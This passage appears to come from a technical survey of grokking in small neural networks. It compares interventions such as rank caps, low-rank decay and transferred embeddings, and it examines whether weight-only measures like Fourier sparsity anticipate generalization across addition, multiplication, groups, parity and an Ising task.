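A simple way to cap a matrix's rank at $r$ is to write it as a product, $W = AB$, where $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows. But training $A$ and $B$ is different from training $W$, even when $r$ is too large to limit the rank. Mehendale and Chopra therefore compared each rank cap with a factorized control in which $r$ was at its maximum.

Their one-hidden-layer network shows why this control is needed. Grokking began at about step 12,500 in the ordinary network, at step 1,667 when the input matrix was factorized without a rank limit, and at step 4,133 when the factorized matrix's rank was capped at 32. The cap seems to make grokking three times as fast if the baseline is the ordinary network, but it makes grokking take 2.5 times as long as in the factorized control.

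Mehendale and Chopra suggest that factorization affects training in two ways. It changes the size and direction of the updates to $W$, which can speed up learning. Weight decay on the two factors also acts as a penalty on $W$'s nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This penalty is weak at the weight decay used for the one-hidden-layer network but strong at the value used for the transformer, which may be why factorization slowed the transformer down.

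For the transformer, they capped the rank of either the MLP's input matrix or the embedding from the start of training, with five seeds per setting. The finished solution needs only about 13 directions of the input matrix and 8 of the embedding, so most of the caps are high enough to allow it.

| Matrix | Maximum rank | Networks that grokked | Mean onset (95% test accuracy) of those that grokked |
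|---|---|---|---|
| None factorized | – | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| MLP input matrix | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| | 16 | 0 of 5 | – |
| | 8 | 0 of 5 | – |

Caps of 32, 24 and 16 on the input matrix did not lower the mean onset. Capping the embedding was worse, and 15 of the 20 capped runs failed to grok. The apparent speed-ups, such as a mean onset of step 16,312 with a capped embedding against 18,050 for the control, are not convincing because each mean leaves out the networks that had not grokked. The embedding results are also erratic, since four runs grokked with a cap of 24 but only one did with the looser cap of 32. Some of the failures may be long delays, because the control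 already took 18,050 steps on average and the main transformer runs stopped at step 25,000.

Even so, the caps are good evidence against the idea that low rank speeds up grokking in this transformer. A network may need extra directions while it is finding the solution, even if it discards them later. Before the transition, the embedding holds memorized information and many competing frequencies, and a cap forces all of it into a few dimensions. Applying the cap only after memorization would test this explanation.

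Mehendale and Chopra also tried a softer method on the one-hidden-layer network, adding the nuclear norm of the input matrix to the loss. A suitable penalty lowered the effective rank at step 11,500 from 115.9 to 78.5 but delayed the onset from step 12,700 to step 16,200. A penalty three times as large stopped the network from learning at all. With the smaller penalty, the effective rank recovered to 100.7 by the end of training, which is unsurprising because the network's general solution uses about 45 frequencies. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether low rank helps a network whose solution uses only four or five.

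### A rank penalty that speeds up grokking

*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026), a preliminary draft, reports the opposite effect. Li trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with two kinds of normalization. One rescales the vectors entering each block, and the other rescales the queries and keys, the vectors that determine how much attention each position receives. Because of the second, multiplying the query or key matrix by a positive number leaves the attention unchanged.

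Ordinary weight decay multiplies every singular value by the same factor, so on its own it can't change what these matrices do. Low-Rank Decay subtracts the same amount from every singular value. If a matrix has singular values 3 and 1, halving both gives 1.5 and 0.5, which is the same matrix after normalization. Subtracting 1 from both gives 2 and 0, which removes the weaker direction. Low-Rank Decay therefore continues to change the attention after memorization, when the gradient of the loss is nearly zero.

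When Li trained on 40% of the table, the network with Low-Rank Decay passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps, while the one with ordinary decay stayed below 50%. The stable rank of the query and key matrices fell from about 35 to about 3 in the first 500 steps under Low-Rank Decay and remained near 25 under ordinary decay. Low-Rank Decay also worked over a wider range of training fractions and decay strengths than ordinary decay did.

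Several differences could reconcile this with the rank caps:

- Li's penalty acts on the attention and MLP matrices. Mehendale and Chopra capped the embedding or the MLP's input matrix, and never the query and key matrices.
- A penalty allows the gradient to strengthen a useful direction again, whereas a cap sets a permanent limit.
- In the transformer without normalization, ordinary weight decay already helps to remove memorizing directions. In Li's network it can't do this directly for the query and key matrices, so a penalty that can do it has more to add.

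The comparison may also favour Low-Rank Decay. Li tested decay coefficients only up to 0.05, compared with 1 in the standard transformer. Li does not give the learning rate, but if it was 0.001, a coefficient of 0.05 would take almost 14,000 steps to halve a weight, so ordinary decay would have done very little in 3,000 steps.

Li scales the subtraction to the size of the matrix. With those settings, 500 steps would lower each singular value by only about 2.5% of the typical singular value. That is far too little to reduce the stable rank from 35 to 3, so either the settings actually used were much stronger or the gradient caused most of the drop.

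Li does not report results across several seeds and says the draft does not establish a causal link between the fall in rank and generalization. Mehendale and Chopra's result is more reliable for the standard transformer because it has matched controls and repeated runs. Li's result leaves open whether removing directions helps in normalized networks. Comparing Low-Rank Decay with ordinary decay at a coefficient of 1, in a transformer without normalization, would show whether the architecture explains the disagreement.

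### Supplying the embedding in advance

If the slow part of grokking is finding the right waves, a network that has them from the start should generalize sooner. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues tested this in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024). They took the embedding from a transformer that had grokked one operation, froze it, and trained the rest of a new transformer on another operation.

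Embeddings from addition and subtraction sped up grokking on each other's tasks. The benefit of a transferred embedding was clearest for $2a + b$ modulo 97. An ordinary network reached only 3.1% test accuracy when trained on 30% of the table, and it needed 50% to grok. With a frozen addition embedding, the network grokked on 30%, but with a frozen multiplication embedding it did not grok even on 90%.

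The multiplication embedding failed even though it also came from a network that had generalized. A trained embedding is therefore not enough, and its structure has to suit the new task. Addition embeddings use a few frequencies, while multiplication embeddings spread over all of them when the numbers are in their usual order.

In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a network without attention on 25% of the addition table modulo 113, using each of four embeddings. The network generalized after a delay with a one-hot embedding, which gives each number its own input, and with number embeddings from an OpenAI language model. With cosines and sines at frequencies chosen in advance, it memorized the training pairs and generalized at the same time.

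Comparing the Fourier embedding with the one-hot embedding is close to a test of Fourier sparsity. The one-hot embedding contains all 56 frequencies at equal strength. It is equivalent, up to a rotation, to an embedding made of a constant and all 56 cosines and sines, with every wave scaled to the same length. The Fourier embedding contains only the chosen frequencies, so it also has a lower rank.

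Low rank alone doesn't explain the result. Xu and colleagues also tried writing each number in binary, which takes seven digits, giving an embedding of rank at most seven. This removed the sharp transition for addition but not for multiplication. Pure waves are therefore not the only useful starting point for addition.

Their later method, GrokTransfer, does not require knowing the right waves. It trains a small, weak network until it begins to generalize, takes its embedding $A$, and starts the larger network with the embedding $AB$, where $B$ is random. Both factors remain trainable. On modular addition this nearly eliminated the larger network's delay, although the weak network still had to go through its own delay first.

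GrokTransfer also limits the embedding's rank, since the rank of $AB$ can't exceed the number of columns in $A$. Unlike in most of Mehendale and Chopra's runs, the limit did not prevent fast generalization, probably because $A$ already contained useful directions, whereas their capped embeddings started from random ones. An embedding's contents therefore seem to matter more than its rank.

Embeddings can also transfer to longer calculations. *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) takes an embedding learned on operations with two numbers and reuses it for sums and products of three or four. In one of these tasks, the average number of steps to grok fell from about 42,000 to 10,300, though the standard deviation exceeded 10,000 steps in both groups.

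These experiments are good evidence that forming a suitable representation takes up much of the delay, but they don't show that the embedding has to become sparse. Furuta and colleagues also froze embeddings at their random initial values, and the networks still grokked addition, subtraction and multiplication. The unembedding developed Fourier structure instead.

This is possible because 97 random vectors with 128 entries each are almost certainly linearly independent, so a later matrix can map them to any other set of 97 vectors, including points on circles. In such a network, the embedding's Gini coefficient, norm and rank stay constant throughout training, so any alarm based on the embedding alone would miss the transition. Measuring the neuron-logit map as well would reduce this risk.

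### What each intervention changed and left free

| Intervention | What it controlled | What it left free or changed as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clamp, Truong and colleagues | Total norm | Rank, frequencies and the split of the norm between matrices were free; the size of the scores changed too |
| Output temperature, Truong | Size of the scores in the loss, at a fixed norm | Rank and frequencies were free; the size of the gradient changed too |
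| Mixing with a matched norm, Truong, Truong and colleagues | Part of each activation vector, and total norm | Weight rank and frequencies were free; the training task became harder |
| Rank cap, Mehendale and Chopra | Maximum rank of one matrix | Norm, frequencies and all other matrices were free; factorization changed how the matrix learned |
| Nuclear-norm penalty, Mehendale and Chopra | Pressure on the singular values of the input matrix | Frequencies were free; the penalty also pushed the norm down |
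| Low-Rank Decay, Li | Pressure on the singular values of attention and MLP matrices | The embedding and unembedding were free and had no decay |
| Frozen embedding, Furuta and colleagues | Every property of the embedding | All later matrices were free |
| GrokTransfer, Xu and colleagues | Starting point and maximum rank of the embedding | The embedding's later values and all other matrices were free |

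None of these interventions changes Fourier sparsity alone. An experiment could do so by taking the embedding of a network that has grokked addition and shuffling the assignment of vectors to numbers. This would break up the embedding's periodic pattern but preserve its norm and rank. If a new network with the original embedding frozen grokked early and one with the shuffled embedding frozen did not, the cause would be the assignment of vectors to numbers rather than the norm or rank.

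## Other algorithms, operations and tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from addition, in networks whose algorithm Nanda and colleagues had already worked out. Someone using these measures on an unfamiliar network would not know the algorithm and might not know the right basis. Even for addition, a clean circular embedding is not enough to tell how the network combines the two numbers.

### Two ways to add on a circle

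*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) compares two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One has ordinary attention, and the other has constant attention, which always gives $a$ and $b$ equal weight. Both networks place the numbers on circles. Both also score about 0.998 on circularity, a weight-only measure that reaches 1 when each of the embedding's four strongest directions is a single wave.

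The network with ordinary attention adds angles in the way Nanda and colleagues described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. For one frequency, it gives candidate answer $c$ the score

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

With constant attention, the network can't use attention to multiply the coordinates of $a$ by those of $b$. It uses what they call the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two points:

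$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa + \cos wb\\ \sin wa + \sin wb\end{pmatrix} = \cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos(w(a+b)/2)\\ \sin(w(a+b)/2)\end{pmatrix}.$$

The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or exactly opposite if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle gives $w(a+b)$ in both cases. The MLP can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and two ReLU neurons together compute an absolute value. The resulting score is

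$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor makes some pairs harder than others. For $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, the pairs (4,4), (0,1), (3,5) and (2,6) all have the answer 1. Clock always gives that answer a score of 1, but Pizza gives it 1.00, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22. The numbers 2 and 6 are almost opposite on the circle, so their midpoint is near the centre, where a small error changes the midpoint's angle a lot. Other frequencies can compensate, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. With only one circle left in its embedding, the Pizza network got 32.8% of the pairs right.

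Zhong and colleagues distinguish the algorithms with two measures, both of which require running the network:

- Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is low if the difference largely determines the score. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85.
- Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between the gradients of a score with respect to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so its gradients should match. The Pizza network scored 99.4% and the Clock network 33.4%.

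None of the three weight-only measures could replace these tests. Both algorithms end by multiplying with $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$, so the neuron-logit map contains the same waves for both. In both, each frequency also takes up two directions of the embedding, so two networks that use different algorithms but the same frequencies could have identical sparsity and rank.

The Pizza network's embedding contains three extra circles that the network hardly uses. The network reaches 99.7% accuracy with only its three main circles and 16.7% with only the extra ones. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles formed early to handle nearly opposite pairs and became less important as weight decay pruned the network. Like the unused frequency 31 in Nanda and colleagues' network, they make it hard to tell from the embedding which frequencies matter.

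Later work disputes whether these are two different algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) study all the neurons in each learned representation as a group. They conclude from hundreds of circuits that networks with constant attention and networks with trainable attention implement the same algorithm through geometrically equivalent representations.

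*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several divisors. In one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks, a neuron with frequency 15 that responds strongly to $a$ also does so to $a \pm 4$, because $59/15 \approx 3.9$. Each frequency therefore narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several frequencies together identify one of them.

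The disagreement is partly about how much detail an algorithm's description should include. The scores of Zhong and colleagues' two networks do differ. For a single circle, the Pizza formula explains about 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's scores, and the Clock formula explains only 75%. But even the Pizza formula leaves the doubling of the angle unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling only by listing the MLP's outputs for every input, and explains it as a form of numerical integration.

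This hardly matters for predicting grokking, because both kinds of network generalize. A bigger problem is that many generalizing networks lack clean circles. Zhong and colleagues varied the width and attention strength of one-layer transformers, and only 34% of those with perfect validation accuracy had a circularity of at least 0.995. With two to four layers, the share was 6–12%. Some networks below that threshold arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve.

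But these figures probably exaggerate how often Fourier sparsity would fail. A direction that mixes two frequencies equally contributes only 0.5 to circularity, even if the whole embedding contains no other frequencies.

### The same task with different weights

How sparse the embedding becomes also depends on the network. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a transformer and two MLPs on a fifth of the table for addition modulo 97. After grokking, the five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's power in the transformer, and 74.7% and 75.6% in the MLPs. If the power were spread evenly, five frequencies would hold about 10%, so all three embeddings are sparse. But a 90% threshold, which would suit the transformer, would miss both MLPs.

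Manir and Rupa suggest that self-attention promotes sparsity. Their comparison can't establish this, because they trained each network with one seed, and the transformer had a different optimizer and much stronger weight decay. Allowing for momentum, decay alone would halve a weight in roughly 2,300 steps in the MLPs and 140 in the transformer. The transformer's top five frequencies also include 0, the constant, so only four of them are waves.

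The two MLPs share the frequencies 6 and 21, which Manir and Rupa interpret as a sign of a common solution. Two sets of five frequencies drawn at random from 48 would share at least two about 8% of the time. The MLPs also used the same random seed. If that gave them the same initial embedding, Ding and colleagues' finding that initial power favours certain frequencies would explain the overlap.

The norm at which these networks grok looks more uniform. In five networks of the same width, the typical weight size at the onset of grokking (99% test accuracy) was between 0.016 and 0.025, and Manir and Rupa attribute this similarity to a threshold set by width. However, the lowest and highest values both come from the transformer, trained with weight decay coefficients of 5 and 1, so changing the weight decay moved the norm more than changing the architecture did.

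Recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, can have both a sparse spectrum and a low rank. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one on addition modulo 113 and found the same six frequencies in its embedding and unembedding. Each matrix needed 12 singular directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, to reach perfect accuracy. Without those 12, accuracy fell to chance. Other runs used six to eight frequencies, always with twice as many singular directions.

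Counting the necessary directions required running the network. A score based only on singular values would have been less clear, because the 12 directions accounted for 85% of the sum of the embedding's singular values. In the unembedding, they accounted for over 95% of the sum, and the singular vectors formed six pairs, each dominated by one frequency.

This could help with an unfamiliar network, because singular vectors come from the matrix itself. Someone who plotted those of the unembedding in numerical order might notice the waves without expecting them. The embedding's singular vectors mixed several frequencies and would be harder to recognize. Rangamani examined only finished networks, so these results don't show whether the structure appears before test accuracy rises.

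Networks that use the same frequencies can also differ in how many neurons they use. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, giving every neuron a gradient of the same size kept nearly all of them in use, compared with about 60% under ordinary training. Deep feedback control, which trains each layer with a signal from a controller instead of the gradient of the loss, kept about 92% in use. Of eight alternative optimizers, only Nero, which normalizes each neuron's gradient separately, kept nearly all neurons in use. All these networks learned the same Fourier algorithm.

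The share of neurons in use can change even after a network has generalized. Switching from ordinary training to equal gradients raised it from 60% to over 95% within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. In these experiments, a neuron remains in use if its gradient is large relative to the weight decay acting on it.

One norm from the same experiments does distinguish generalization from memorization. It measures only the component of the weights along directions in which small changes leave the training outputs unchanged. At the end of training, this norm averaged 5.3–8.5 under the learning rules that grokked and 26–135 under those that only memorized. But finding these directions requires the training inputs, and among runs with the same learning rule, the norm did not predict which would grok.

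### Scores for addition and multiplication

Furuta and colleagues designed two weight-only scores for comparing operations. Let $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$ be the sizes of the embedding's cosine and sine parts at frequency $k$, and $N$ the number of frequencies. Fourier Frequency Density (FFD) is the share of cosines and sines that are more than half as strong as the strongest of their kind:

$$\text{FFD} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\mathbb{1}\left[\frac{\mu_k}{\max_i \mu_i} > \tfrac12\right] + \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{\nu_k}{\max_i \nu_i} > \tfrac12\right]\right).$$

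Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If four of 48 frequencies stand out, FFD is $8/96 = 0.083$. Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR) measures how evenly each frequency divides between its cosine and its sine:

$$\text{FCR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\min\left(\frac{\mu_k}{\nu_k}, \frac{\nu_k}{\mu_k}\right).$$

It is 1 if the two parts are equally strong at every frequency and close to 0 if one of them dominates.

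FFD suits addition and subtraction, where it falls as the network groks while FCR stays high. For multiplication, FCR is the better measure because it falls while FFD stays at 1. Both fall for $ab + b$, which combines the two operations. FFD did not change for $a^2 + ab + b^2$, which the network did not learn. This is some evidence that a falling FFD is specific to generalization. However, the score gives little warning of generalization, since in elementary arithmetic the FFD or FCR curve bent at almost the same time as test accuracy levelled off.

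For $a^n + b^n$, Furuta and colleagues found that FCR falls more when $n$ is even. A likely reason is that $a$ and $-a$ then have the same $n$th power, so the network can use the same embedding vector for both. Such an embedding contains only cosines, because a sine changes sign between $a$ and $-a$.

### Multiplication as addition in another order

Multiplication appears to use every frequency because numerical order is the wrong order for it. For $p = 7$, the powers of 3 run through all the non-zero numbers:

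| Exponent $n$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3^n$ modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 6. For example, 4 and 5 have exponents 4 and 5, which add up to 9, or 3 modulo 6. The number with exponent 3 is 6, which matches $4 \times 5 = 20 = 14 + 6$. A network can therefore multiply by rotation if it arranges the numbers around a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Only 0 has no discrete logarithm, so it needs separate treatment.

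In numerical order, this circle has exactly a third of its power at each of the three frequencies. For every prime, a single circle in discrete-logarithm order spreads its power equally over all the ordinary frequencies, which is a classical result about Gauss sums. Leaving 0 aside, such an embedding would have a Gini coefficient of 0, the same as a lookup table, even though it contains only one wave in discrete-logarithm order. This would explain why FFD stays at 1.

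Discrete-logarithm order also helps to explain FCR. In this order, $-1$ (6 in the example) is always halfway round the circle. Each number therefore lies opposite its negative at odd frequencies, which produces only sines in numerical order, and coincides with it at even frequencies, which produces only cosines. FCR falls if the network relies mainly on odd or mainly on even frequencies. If it used both equally, FCR would stay at 1 despite the structure, so sparsity in the right order should be the more reliable measure.

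Sivasankar tested the effect of the order on multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113, with 20 transformers for each modulus. The test averaged the activation of each neuron in one hidden layer over all inputs with the same answer, then arranged these averages in discrete-logarithm, numerical and random orders. Each arrangement was scored with Sivasankar's synchronization measure. This measure requires activations, but the same reordering would work on the columns of $W_E$.

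The score reached a threshold of 0.5 first in discrete-logarithm order in all 60 networks, and in 59 of 60 when it had to stay above the threshold for 500 steps. With that stricter rule, the average lead times before the onset (95% test accuracy) were:

| Modulus | Discrete-logarithm order | Numerical order | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1,960 | −2,311 | −2,929 |
| 97 | 1,237 | −1,327 | −1,143 |
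| 113 | 405 | −2,306 | −2,300 |

Someone who looked only at the numerical order would conclude that the structure appears after grokking. The difference for modulus 97 is larger than the table shows, because the averages leave out networks that never met the rule, and nine of the 20 never met it in numerical order.

A fixed threshold of 0.5 favours the discrete-logarithm order, because untrained networks score higher in it. For modulus 97, 95% of untrained networks scored below 0.24 in that order and below 0.05 in numerical order. When Sivasankar required the same rise above each order's untrained level, the score in discrete-logarithm order still reached its threshold first in at least 16 of the 20 networks for every modulus.

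However, the measured layer may not perform the main computation. In one earlier network trained on addition, deleting this layer reduced accuracy by only 11.9 percentage points, while deleting any other component reduced it by at least 88.

### Other groups

Modular addition and multiplication of non-zero numbers each form a group, a set of elements with an operation that can always be undone. In a general group, irreducible representations replace waves. Each representation assigns a matrix to every element, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. If the order of combination doesn't matter, each matrix is a single complex number and the representations are ordinary waves.

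Sivasankar compared irreducible representations with random orders on six groups. Four were products of two cyclic groups, equivalent to two modular additions side by side. The others were the permutations of five objects and the dihedral group of rotations and reflections of a 16-sided polygon. For each group, the score reached the threshold earlier with irreducible representations in all runs or all but one. With equal rises, the result held in every test for the permutations and three of the products, in seven of ten tests for the fourth product, and in none for the dihedral group.

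This is partly because, for groups in which the order of combination matters, such as the dihedral group, the score counts only representations with matrices larger than $1 \times 1$. When the dihedral networks reached the threshold, about half of their power was in the $1 \times 1$ representations, compared with 15% in untrained networks. Neurons that share a $1 \times 1$ representation have the same pattern of activations up to scale, so their agreement is visible in any order. Including these representations moved the comparison in the expected direction, but not significantly.

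With the wrong basis, the signal usually still appears, but later. By the end of training, most neurons in these networks had nearly the same activation pattern, and the random orders scored 0.47–0.63 on average. A high score in a fully trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the chosen basis.

### Parity

In sparse parity, the input is a string of $n$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is the product of $k$ of them. The task has no circular structure, and the network has to learn which $k$ values matter. With $n = 50$ and $k = 3$ there are 19,600 possible sets, and the product of any wrong set, even a partly correct one, matches the answer only half the time. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

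*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* argues that training makes steady progress during the flat stretch. The gradient contains information about the relevant inputs from the start, and training gradually amplifies it. If training were a random search, a few runs would finish almost immediately by luck, but none did in a million trials. The paper measures progress by how far the weights have moved from their initial values, which requires a copy of the initial weights but no data or basis.

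It is doubtful whether this measure would work for grokking. In the main parity experiments, the network trains on new examples at every step, so it has no fixed training set to memorize. In modular arithmetic, memorization moves the weights a long way within a few hundred steps, whether or not the network later generalizes. The distance moved would therefore probably give the same false alarms as other early measures.

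The results on weight norm transfer only partly to parity. When Truong and colleagues trained an MLP on a fixed parity dataset, a fourfold change in learning rate changed the grokking time by a factor of about four, but changed the weight norm at the onset of grokking by only about 3%. As in modular addition, weight decay affected this norm. But on parity the norm also changed with the amount of training data, so anyone using it as a warning of grokking would need a separate reference value for each dataset size.

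On parity, holding the norm high delayed grokking no more than using weaker weight decay at the same norm. Truong and colleagues contrast this with modular addition, although their control for addition did not include weak decay. They suggest that parity has many general solutions with different norms, while addition has almost only one, but they did not test this.

### A task without visible progress

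Some tasks may have no hidden progress to measure. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained a small image network on the Ising model, a physics model of a magnet. Each input is a $16 \times 16$ grid of spins pointing up or down, and the network classifies the grid as coming from the ordered or the disordered phase. They induced grokking by enlarging the initial weights.

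The trained network relies on the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring spins disagree. Manning-Coe and colleagues therefore tracked the correlation between each layer's activations and the energy, which stayed roughly constant until the network generalized. By contrast, in a one-hidden-layer network trained on modular addition, the average IPR of the neurons' weights rose throughout the delay before generalization.

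During the delay on the Ising task, training moved the weights almost straight toward zero, which means that weight decay was shrinking them all by nearly the same proportion. The norm can therefore fall long before grokking even when no new feature is visible. This supports the concern that an early fall in the norm reflects weight decay rather than a growing circuit. The result doesn't prove that nothing was forming, because the network may have been changing in ways that the correlation with energy could not detect.

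### The cost of finding the right basis

Manning-Coe and colleagues had to construct a separate measure by hand for each task. For addition, the basis came from Nanda and colleagues' reverse engineering of a trained network. Nanda cautioned that restricted and excluded loss require someone to understand the final circuit first. The same therefore applies to Fourier sparsity, even though it can be computed without data.

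Knowing the task can sometimes make reverse engineering unnecessary. Sivasankar recommends using the task's group as the default basis when that group is known. For multiplication, this would have led to discrete logarithms without examining any network. However, this approach requires knowing which task the network is learning, and most tasks outside algebra have no obvious group.

Reverse engineering is also much harder for large models. In "Interpretability team priorities update", Jack Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Without a full explanation, Fourier sparsity has no obvious counterpart in these models.
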